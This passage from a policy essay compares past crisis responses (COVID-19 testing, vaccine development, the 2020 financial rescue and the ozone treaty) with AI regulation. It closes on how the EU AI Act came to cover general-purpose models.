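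University and hospital laboratories could have filled the gap in testing, but an emergency rule prevented them. They can normally use their own tests without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but once the government declared an emergency, the FDA required a special authorisation for each COVID-19 test. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed an application and then learned that the agency also required a paper copy and a disc by post. Another group in Seattle had nasal swabs from a flu study but no permission to test them for the new virus. In late February its researchers tested them anyway and found an infected teenager who had not travelled abroad, but regulators told them to stop testing.

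Until 27 February the CDC also reserved testing mainly for people who had been to China or met a known patient, so doctors had little chance of detecting local spread. On 26 February the FDA let state laboratories leave out the faulty component, and on 29 February it let qualified laboratories use their own tests while it considered their applications. By then the CDC had tested fewer than 500 people. About three weeks had passed since the first reports of the fault, enough time for infections to double four to seven times.

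The FDA had a sensible reason for its rule, since infectious people are sent home when a bad test misses their infection. When it allowed companies to sell antibody tests without authorisation that March, many inaccurate ones reached the market, and it had to tighten the rules in May. The mistake in February was letting the whole country depend on one test with no replacement ready.

### South Korea and Taiwan

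South Korea and the United States found their first cases within a day of each other. On 27 January South Korean officials met about 20 diagnostics companies and promised them quick approval. They authorised the first commercial kit on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's test. Both countries were using emergency powers over medical tests, but South Korea used its powers to bring in private companies. By the end of February South Korea had tested more than 50,000 people.

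South Korea passed the law because of an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadlier but less contagious coronavirus disease. A traveller brought it to the country in May 2015, and it infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38. The government angered the public by at first refusing to name the hospitals. Within months the legislature required officials to publish where patients had been and let investigators obtain phone locations and card payment records. Regulators then created the emergency route for approving tests.

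An outbreak centred on a church in Daegu, detected on 18 February 2020, soon tested the system severely. South Korea's daily cases peaked at 909 on 29 February. Officials tested the church's members, opened drive-through testing sites and isolated people who tested positive. New cases fell below 100 a day by mid-March without a national stay-at-home order. South Korea had recorded 282 deaths by the end of June, compared with the 48,600 that Knock and colleagues estimated for England, which has a slightly larger population.

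Taiwan acted even sooner, inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan from 31 December 2019, the day it emailed the WHO. In late January it banned the export of masks and linked its immigration records to its health insurance database, so that doctors could see whether a patient had recently been to an affected area. Seven people died of COVID-19 there in 2020. Taiwan had suffered badly from severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), another coronavirus, in 2003, when the authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with about a thousand people inside. In 2004 it set up a permanent command centre for epidemics.

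The Independent Panel found the same pattern more widely, with countries that had lived through SARS or MERS quickly adapting their existing plans. But experience of an earlier outbreak was neither necessary nor enough to contain COVID-19. SARS hardly touched New Zealand, which contained COVID-19 well. Canada created a national public health agency after SARS killed 44 people there, yet it had more than 8,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of June 2020. Exercises were a poor substitute for experience. British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016 and recommended studying South Korea's response, but four years later the UK's main pandemic plan was still for influenza.

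South Korea's fast response reduced privacy, because officials published patients' movements in so much detail that neighbours could sometimes identify them. Taiwan succeeded early but was then slow to vaccinate. It had vaccinated only about 1% of its population when the virus began to spread widely in May 2021, and several hundred people died. Both places had many more deaths in 2022, when the far more contagious Omicron variant arrived, but by then most people had been vaccinated.

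### When share prices registered the threat

Investors could act on the news from Wuhan without anyone's permission. American shares dipped about 3% in late January but recovered and reached a record on 19 February, almost three weeks after the WHO's declaration. By that day China had reported more than 74,000 cases and Wuhan had been locked down for four weeks. The S&P 500 fell 3.4% on Monday 24 February, after Italy sealed off several towns over the weekend, and more than 11% that week. By 23 March it was 34% below its peak.

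Some investors had taken the outbreak seriously earlier, but mainly as a Chinese problem. Oil prices fell in January, and Chinese shares lost almost 8% on 3 February, the first trading day after the Lunar New Year holiday. The economists Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found that American companies with close ties to China did worse than others in late January and early February. Investors were pricing in factory closures in China much more than the chance of closures at home.

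The record high may have been reasonable. China's reported cases were slowing, and fewer than 1,000 had been reported elsewhere, more than half of them aboard one cruise ship. Share prices also reflect an average over possible outcomes. If investors had seen a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic that would cut prices by a third, shares should have fallen by only about 3%, which is roughly what happened in late January. It is harder to explain why they then rose to a record while the virus was appearing in more countries.

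Investors reacted later than Taiwan and the WHO but two to four weeks before most Western governments. The fall in share prices on 24 February gave ministers a clear public signal, but Britain did not lock down until four weeks later. Share prices are an unreliable measure of danger to people because they track company profits. Helped by enormous government support, the S&P 500 was back at a record by 18 August 2020, before most of the pandemic's deaths.

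### Reforms since the pandemic

Britain's governments had a chance to apply the lesson within six months, but having recognised the danger once did little to help them decide faster. In September 2020 SAGE advised a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but England did not lock down until 5 November. Hallett called the repeated failures of that autumn "inexcusable", because by then officials had better data, more tests and ample warning. She thought a September circuit breaker might have made the November lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. Scotland used strict local measures quickly and avoided a national lockdown that autumn, though the more contagious Alpha variant overwhelmed all four nations in the winter.

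International reform has been slow. In 2024, WHO members amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alarm, a "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. The new level addresses the complaint that governments had not understood the emergency declaration of January 2020, but a stronger term may not change their preference for waiting.

In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement, more than three years after deciding to negotiate one. Under its central bargain, countries will quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers will make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic. The members left the details to an annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026 and still have not completed. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex,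 and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States took no part in the final negotiations and left the WHO in January 2026.

Governments have also done little to settle how to oversee research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory, but the possibility of a laboratory escape drew attention to experiments that could start a pandemic. The US government had already stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, then resumed in 2017 with a special review that covered very few projects. In May 2024 it announced a broader policy, to begin a year later. The day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. He also ordered a halt, until the replacement was ready, to federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function"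 research, which can make a pathogen more contagious or deadly. Officials missed the deadline. The halt was a quick stopgap, but it did not cover privately funded work, and it left researchers unsure which experiments it applied to.

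## COVID-19 vaccines and the economic rescue: the fastest responses

Governments that had wasted February 2020 were giving their citizens a tested COVID-19 vaccine by December. The economic response was even faster. Within five weeks of the first steep fall in share prices, the Federal Reserve and Congress had assembled a larger rescue than in 2008. These two responses support the adaptation premise better than anything else in recent decades.

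### From genome to vaccine in 326 days

The genome of the virus became public on 10 January 2020, US time. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* that the US National Institutes of Health and the company Moderna settled the design of their vaccine within 24 hours and began making a batch fit for human use within five days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 66 days after the genome appeared.

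Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the genome appeared. The United States authorised it on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Russia had approved a vaccine in August, but before any large trial, so December is the fairer date. In *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* (2026), Hallett, chair of the UK inquiry, put the usual time to develop a vaccine at 10 to 20 years. The previous record was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

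For an epidemic, 326 days is still a very long lag. If infections had kept doubling every three days, they would have doubled more than a hundred times in that period, so the virus would have run out of people to infect long before the vaccine was ready. Most people were still uninfected in December only because lockdowns and ordinary caution had slowed the spread. By then the official death count was about 1.5 million. But more people died in 2021 than in 2020, so in countries that could get doses, the vaccine came after serious harm and before much of the worst harm.

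### Work done before the outbreak

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions for making a protein. The Moderna and Pfizer vaccines use tiny particles of fat to deliver mRNA for the "spike", the protein that the coronavirus uses to enter cells. The body's cells then make the spike, and the immune system learns to attack it. But the spike changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognise the earlier shape. Researchers working on MERS had already found that two small substitutions in the protein keep it in its earlier shape, and that the same change worked in other coronaviruses. Corbett and colleagues had also used an mRNA vaccine of this design to protect mice from a lethal dose of MERS.

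The manufacturing method was ready too. Producing a protein vaccine for a first trial typically takes more than a year, while an mRNA vaccine takes weeks. According to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*, decades of research had led to the first human trials of an mRNA influenza vaccine in 2015.

The 326 days therefore don't include most of the work. Researchers were also better prepared because the new virus was a coronavirus. Corbett and colleagues count 24 other families of virus that infect humans, and researchers would have been much less prepared for an outbreak from many of them. HIV still had no vaccine in 2020, 37 years after scientists identified it, despite plenty of money and effort.

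Some of the speed was luck. *Critical Path to First-in-Human Batches of ChAdOx Vectors, Including for Emergency Response*, written by the people who made the first batch of the Oxford vaccine, says that losing any of a handful of experienced staff could have wrecked the effort. Their facility also happened to be making a similar product when the pandemic began.

The first drug shown to save the lives of COVID-19 patients was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that had existed for decades. RECOVERY, a large British trial, began in March 2020 and by June had found that the drug reduced deaths among the sickest patients. Hallett cites an estimate that it had saved a million lives worldwide by March 2021.

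### Paying before the results

Vaccine companies normally finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, because most candidates fail and later trials are very expensive. This precaution accounts for much of the decade that developing a vaccine usually takes, and governments could remove that delay by taking on the financial risk themselves.

The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, began on 15 May 2020. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit for Congress, reports that the programme backed six vaccines of three different types and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Companies built up large-scale production while trials were still running, so they would have had to throw away the doses if a vaccine failed. They also overlapped the trial stages. One company said it would normally take six months to review its second-stage data before starting the third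 stage, but in 2020 it took three weeks. Every company still tested its vaccine on a small group before giving it to thousands of people.

Britain made the same bet. Kate Bingham, who led its Vaccine Taskforce, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that she had warned the prime minister that the chances of success were small and that the government would have to spend before anyone knew which vaccine worked. Backing several candidates improves the odds. If each of six had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 91%. The real odds were worse, because all six targeted the same spike protein and could have failed together.

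The final trials were large. Pfizer's had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. Of the first 170 to fall ill with COVID-19, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95%. A trial of this kind ends once enough people have caught the disease, so the autumn wave of infections shortened it.

### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

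The most widely cited estimate of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented comes from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). The study fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, to infer how readily the virus was spreading at each point, then reran the model with the same transmission but no vaccines. Using officially reported deaths, it estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths (95% range 13.7 to 15.9 million) between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. Because many countries record deaths poorly, the study also used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. That raised the estimate to 19.8 million (19.1 to 20.4 million), or 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

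Those ranges are too narrow. Without vaccines, governments would have kept restrictions for longer and frightened people would have stayed at home, but Watson and colleagues did not account for this. A study by John Ioannidis and others, summarised in Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*, gave a far lower estimate, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, over a longer period. Much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how deadly an infection is, which Ioannidis has argued since 2020 that most models overestimate.

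The vaccines appear to have been a good investment on either estimate of deaths averted. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing and delivering them cost $79.4 billion, including $42.7 billion in advance purchases, and returned between $60 and $809 per dollar, depending mainly on how one values a life saved. The calculation uses Watson and colleagues' estimate of 19.8 million deaths averted. Cutting the benefit to an eighth, roughly in line with Ioannidis's estimate, would still leave it several times the cost.

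### The months that were still lost

Moderna designed its vaccine in January 2020 and received authorisation in December, and testing took up most of the time between. In March, the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed speeding up testing with human challenge trials, in which researchers would give young, healthy volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them to the virus. Because everyone would be exposed, a trial of about a hundred people could show within weeks whether the vaccine worked. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part.

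Critics objected that doctors had no cure to offer a volunteer who fell seriously ill, and that nobody could give informed consent to unknown long-term effects. Results in 25-year-olds might not hold for 80-year-olds, who most needed protection. A small trial would also miss rare side effects, so thousands of people would still have to take the vaccine before regulators could judge its safety. Even the large trials were too small to reveal the rare blood clots that the AstraZeneca vaccine caused, which doctors noticed in March 2021.

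Britain ran a challenge study without a vaccine. It announced the funding in October 2020 and infected the first of 36 volunteers the following March. About half caught the virus and none became seriously ill. Preparation took five months, so a challenge trial would probably have saved time only if work on it had started in the spring of 2020. It might then have produced an answer in August or September instead of November. Roughly 700,000 people died of COVID-19 worldwide between the beginning of September and the first vaccinations, though early doses were too scarce to have saved more than a fraction of them. Challenge trials are easier to defend when the disease is treatable. Insights.bio's *A malaria proof point and the world's first pertussis challenge trial* reports the opening of one for a vaccine against whooping cough, which antibiotics can treat.

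Manufacturing was the next constraint. Operation Warp Speed had aimed for 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. GAO found that one factory was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week.

Poor countries waited longest for vaccines. After a year of vaccination, 68.8% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with 3.6% in low-income countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing doses, had aimed to cover 20% of the population in poorer countries by the end of 2021. It fell short because rich countries had bought much of the supply, manufacturers broke their contracts with it, and some doses arrived close to expiry. Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting the target would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries than vaccines did.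 The pandemic agreement is meant to prevent a repeat, but the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Vaccines and Global Health* (2026) reports that negotiators want until 2027 to finish its annex on sharing.

Governments now officially aim to produce vaccines within 100 days of recognising a new threat, but support for this goal is slipping. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and the secretariat that tracks the goal, IPPS (2026), warned that the political and economic foundations of preparedness had weakened.

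### The rescue of March 2020, day by day

In March 2020 investors tried to sell almost everything they owned for cash, including US government bonds, which they normally buy when they are afraid. The table draws on timelines from Congress's Joint Economic Committee and the American Action Forum, a think tank whose *Timeline* (2020) records the Federal Reserve's actions.

| March 2020 | Measure | What already existed |
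|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Fed cuts its interest rate by half a percentage point between scheduled meetings | Ordinary powers |
| 12 | The Fed offers $1.5 trillion in short-term loans against securities | A programme it had started in September 2019 |
| 15 (Sunday) | The Fed cuts its rate almost to zero and promises to buy at least $700 billion of bonds | Bond-buying, used from 2008 |
| 17 | The Fed lends to securities dealers and buys companies' short-term debt | Two facilities from 2008 |
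| 18 | The Fed supports money market funds; the president signs a law on sick leave and testing | A facility modelled on one from 2008; the law was new |
| 19 | The Fed offers dollars to nine more foreign central banks | Agreements from 2007 and 2008 |
| 23 | The Fed removes the limit on its bond purchases and promises to buy large companies' bonds | One revived lending facility; buying company bonds was new |
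| 27 | The president signs the CARES Act, worth over $2 trillion | A new law |

Most of the emergency lending relied on Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, the Depression-era power the Fed had used for AIG. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Recent Actions in Response to COVID-19* (2020) counted six such facilities by the end of the month, some new and some brought back from 2008. Reusing earlier tools saved a lot of time. *The Fed Goes to War*, a Money and Banking commentary from that month, gives the example of the swap lines through which foreign central banks borrow dollars. The Fed took nearly ten months to develop them in 2007 and 2008, but in 2020 it restored them at once to the same 14 central banks.

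Investors believed the Fed's promise to buy company bonds, so the implementation lag was almost zero. They began lending to large companies again within days, although the Fed bought no bonds until May and its purchases never exceeded about $14 billion.

Congress acted nearly as quickly. Senate leaders introduced their bill on 19 March, the Senate passed it 96 to 0 on 25 March, and households began receiving payments of up to $1,200 per adult in mid-April. Unemployment reached 14.8% that month but had fallen to 6.3% by January 2021. Employment took a little over two years to pass its old peak, in mid-2022, compared with more than six years after the 2008 crisis. The recovery wasn't due entirely to the rescue, since many businesses had closed because of the virus and could reopen.

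### What the speed cost

Congress wanted to replace lost wages, but many states ran their unemployment benefits on software too old to calculate a different top-up for each person. It therefore gave every recipient an extra $600 a week, and most received more than they had earned at work. Weak screening also allowed fraud, which GAO later estimated took between $100 billion and $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits. The loans that small businesses did not have to repay if they kept their staff were also poorly targeted. The economist David Autor and colleagues calculated that the loans cost roughly $170,000 to $260,000 for each job preserved for a year.

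The more serious criticism of the economic rescue is that it added to inflation, which reached 9.1% in the United States in June 2022. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, had warned in February 2021 that a further $1.9 trillion of spending was far too much, and Congress passed it that March. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed estimated that government support had added about three percentage points to American inflation by the end of 2021. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the initial surge to energy and food prices and to shortages of goods. Both explanations can be true, because shortages are worse when people have more to spend.

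The Fed lent trillions within days but was much slower to withdraw its support. Inflation reached 5% in May 2021, but officials expected it to fade and waited ten months, until March 2022, to take the unpopular step of raising interest rates. The rate rises of 2022 caused bond losses that helped sink Silicon Valley Bank.

### Conditions that AI may not share

These two responses had unusual advantages that a response to dangerous AI may lack. Officials could track deaths and bond prices daily, and researchers could count who fell ill in vaccine trials. A dangerous tendency in an AI system might not show up in any such measure before it does great harm. Hardly anyone gained from the virus, whereas companies and their customers benefit from AI systems that could prove dangerous. Research on MERS had also produced a vaccine design that needed only small changes, and nobody can be sure that existing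 work on AI safety contains anything comparable.

Each country could vaccinate its own people and support its own banks without a rival's permission. Rivalry even helped, because Russia, China, Britain and the United States all wanted to be first with a vaccine. In AI, rivalry speeds up the technology that creates the danger, and a government may fear that if it restrains its own developers, another country's will overtake them.

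The record of 2020 is therefore a reasonable guide to AI problems with a technical fix that each country or company can adopt alone, such as repairing software that AI has learned to break into. Governments could pay for several such fixes in advance, as they did with vaccines, and keep emergency powers ready, as the Fed did after 2008. The 2020 record is a poor guide to problems that require developers to hold back, for which the Fed's ten-month delay in raising interest rates is the closer precedent.

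## The ozone treaty: action before the worst harm

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that governments adopted on 16 September 1987, required chemical companies to stop making a profitable product used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam all over the world. No industry had to do that for the vaccines or the economic rescue of 2020. Every country has since ratified the treaty. The response was not quick, although it is the usual example of timely global action. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, and production in rich countries continued for eight years after that.

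### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers adopted them around 1930 because, unlike earlier refrigerants, they neither burn nor poison people. They are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

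Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the second step and can start again, so a single atom can destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules. In most places the chlorine soon ends up in other compounds that don't destroy ozone. Antarctica is different because of the polar vortex, a ring of winter winds that traps extremely cold air. Clouds form in that air, and reactions on their particles turn the harmless compounds back into forms that release chlorine when sunlight returns in spring. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's United Nations staff, notes that bromine from human activities destroys ozone there too.

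The main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years, so one year's production adds only a little to the damage.

### From a paper to a treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. Production of the two main CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, which doubles it every seven years. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and the industry called the idea speculation. In 1975 DuPont, the leading manufacturer with about a quarter of world production, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

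Before the US government acted, American shoppers bought fewer aerosol sprays, which accounted for about half of the country's CFC use, and some companies switched to other propellants. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, while the European Community agreed only to reduce aerosol use by 30%.

The aerosol bans and shoppers' choices were a stopgap, but they probably kept a large amount of chlorine out of the stratosphere while diplomats did very little. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982, and had only returned to its 1974 level by 1987. If production had kept growing at 10% a year, total production over those 13 years would have been about 27 times the 1974 output instead of about 11 times, though growth might have slowed anyway.

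Further regulation stalled in the early 1980s. Aerosols had been easier to regulate because other propellants already existed. The US Environmental Protection Agency suggested wider limits in 1980, but the Reagan administration did not pursue them. The science also began to seem less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that steady CFC production would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. It lowered that estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. DuPont wound down its research on substitutes. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical.

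Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by a third or more since the early 1970s. No model had predicted anything like it. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software flagged them as probable errors, and scientists were still checking them when Farman published.

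Negotiations on binding limits began in December 1986, while scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine, winds or solar activity had caused the ozone hole. The negotiators agreed not to discuss the hole, although pictures of it had alarmed the public and almost certainly influenced the negotiators too. Aircraft flying from Chile gathered the decisive evidence that chlorine was the cause in August and September 1987, and NASA announced the results two weeks after the treaty was signed. Governments therefore accepted costly limits before they had proof of harm, which is the strongest point in the treaty's favour.

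The treaty's first version was too weak. It required rich countries to halve their CFC use by 1998, which would have left stratospheric chlorine rising well into this century. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1 January 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. If the Vienna Convention counts as acceptance of the problem, the recognition lag was almost eleven years, the decision lag was two and a half, and the implementation lag in rich countries was a little over eight.

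### Why governments agreed

A small number of companies, mostly American and European, made nearly all the world's CFCs, so regulators could limit production at a few dozen factories instead of policing hundreds of millions of refrigerators. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so losing them would not ruin the company.

DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes for CFCs ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. That September it endorsed international limits, but it continued to resist a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern mid-latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

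DuPont may have changed its position to keep its 1975 promise once the evidence was good enough. Or it may have seen a chance to replace a cheap product with more expensive ones that competitors would struggle to copy, and preferred worldwide limits to American rules that would bind only itself and its domestic rivals. The commercial explanation fits the timing better for 1986, when the evidence on cause was still disputed, and the promise fits better for 1988. The threat of regulation mattered in both years. DuPont had cut back its research when regulation looked unlikely and revived it when regulation looked likely, so if governments had waited for substitutes before regulating, they would probably have waited much longer.

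The treaty also dealt with countries that might stay out and sell CFCs to everyone else. Members had to ban CFC imports from outsiders, and later exports to them. Each country that joined left outsiders with fewer trading partners. China and India, which had large populations and few refrigerators, objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. Trade penalties alone did not bring them in, and they joined after the London meeting created a fund to help developing countries with the cost. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, including $335 million in unspent money carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

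The treaty's most unusual feature was its procedure for tightening the limits. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. But members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the schedule for chemicals already on the list, and the new dates bind all members, including those who voted against. Scientific panels report regularly on what has changed. This process made a weak first agreement worth signing, because governments could strengthen it within a few years without starting again. Richard Stolarski, one of the scientists who first worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

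### The world avoided

The best-known estimate of what the treaty prevented comes from a simulation by Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. Their model combined atmospheric chemistry with winds and temperatures, so ozone loss and air circulation could affect each other. They assumed that nobody regulated CFCs or similar chemicals and that production grew by 3% a year, far slower than it had before 1974.

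In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The actual loss today is roughly 2% to 3%. By the simulated 2060s, sunburning radiation in the northern summer had more than doubled, and people in Washington would have burned in about five minutes.

In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed constant until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years. As the air there cooled, the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole began there too. Someone who monitored only that part of the atmosphere would have had seventy years of reassuring measurements before the collapse, and by then decades of chlorine would have accumulated.

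Without the Montreal Protocol, governments would surely still have acted at some point before 2065, if only because people would have been getting sunburned within minutes. Newman and colleagues did not try to predict that response, so their 67% figure should not be used as a forecast. A fairer comparison is with a treaty that came ten or twenty years late. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated in 2015 that without the protocol the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011. That damage would have been serious, but the world could have recovered from it.

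### A recovery that takes most of a century

If countries keep to current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates come from the last full assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, published in 2022 and summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). More recent accounts put the Antarctic recovery somewhat later. For example, Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, gives the 2070s.

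Progress is hard to see from one year to the next. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the weakest since 1992. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributed to an unusually strong polar vortex. The quantity of ozone-depleting chemicals is a better guide. In the Antarctic stratosphere, it peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared.

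Some of the remaining delay comes from a gap in the treaty. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that companies may still use the controlled chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. The leaks have turned out to be larger. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions and debris from spacecraft could delay recovery by up to a decade.

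Enforcement has relied on air measurements as well as countries' own reports. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. The scientists could locate the source because monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan were downwind of it. Many other regions have no such station. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed adding stations but could not agree on the arrangements.

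### How much was luck

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought the world had been extremely lucky. Atom for atom, bromine destroys about 60 times as much ozone as chlorine, because its compounds break apart easily in sunlight and it does not need polar clouds to become active. In his Nobel lecture, Crutzen argued that if industry had built its refrigerants around bromine, an ozone hole would have existed everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough chemistry to explain it. Chlorine was cheaper, which gave companies a reason to prefer it, but ozone played no part in the choice because nobody in 1930 knew of the danger.

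The discovery of the hole was fortunate too. Farman's group had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, mostly without finding anything remarkable, and such a programme is an obvious target for budget cuts. The worst early damage was also a nearly ideal warning, because it was frightening enough to push governments towards stricter limits but occurred over a continent with almost no inhabitants, so it did relatively little harm to people.

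Governments acted before the harm peaked and well before it became irreversible. They were too late to prevent all serious harm, because the ozone hole had already opened and will keep returning for decades. A treaty thirteen years after the warning was soon enough mainly because the danger grew slowly. Even at the growth rate of the early 1970s, CFC production would have doubled only about twice in that time. COVID-19 infections in England doubled twice in about a week in March 2020, and the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling twice every eight to fourteen months.

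## AI rules in the European Union and China: years against months

AI changed while European lawmakers were writing rules for it, unlike the few chemicals covered by the ozone treaty, which stayed the same while diplomats negotiated. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI law in April 2021. Nineteen months later, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could do almost any task involving text. The proposal had no category for the model behind it. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT within four months of its release, and China had rules for such chatbots in force within nine. The EU could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026.

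### A draft organised by use

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces the first public sign of the law to a few cryptic sentences in a Commission paper for a summit in 2019. Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation that July, before she took over as the Commission's president, and the Commission published a White Paper in 2020. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) then sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk:

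- Unacceptable uses, such as government schemes that score citizens on their behaviour, which the law would ban.
- High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing credit or controlling borders. Developers would have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight.
- Limited-risk uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes, which would need a notice telling people that they were dealing with AI.
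- Minimal-risk uses, such as spam filters, which would have no new duties.

The scheme resembled EU safety law for toys and lifts, where a manufacturer's duties depend on what the product is for. But a general-purpose model has many uses, such as writing poems, correcting programs and ranking job applicants. Under the draft, OpenAI's main duty for ChatGPT would have been to tell users that they were talking to a machine. A company that built a recruitment tool on the same model would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements, even though it could not inspect OpenAI's training data.

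The omission wasn't simply bad luck, because OpenAI had offered GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, to developers since June 2020, ten months before the draft. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal mentions a "single future-proof definition of AI". That definition was broad enough to include ChatGPT, but the duties depended on what a system was used for.

### How general-purpose models got into the law

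An EU law needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, suggested leaving general-purpose systems outside the law unless somebody put them to a regulated use. France later took over the chair and proposed including them. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the French definition, which covered systems that perform "generally applicable functions" such as translation and answering questions. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. It had therefore noticed the gap before ChatGPT's release, but it left the Commission to work out the requirements later.

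ChatGPT made regulation urgent, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes European policymakers as caught off guard by how quickly millions of people took it up. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed specific duties for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. That November France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties, preferring codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December.

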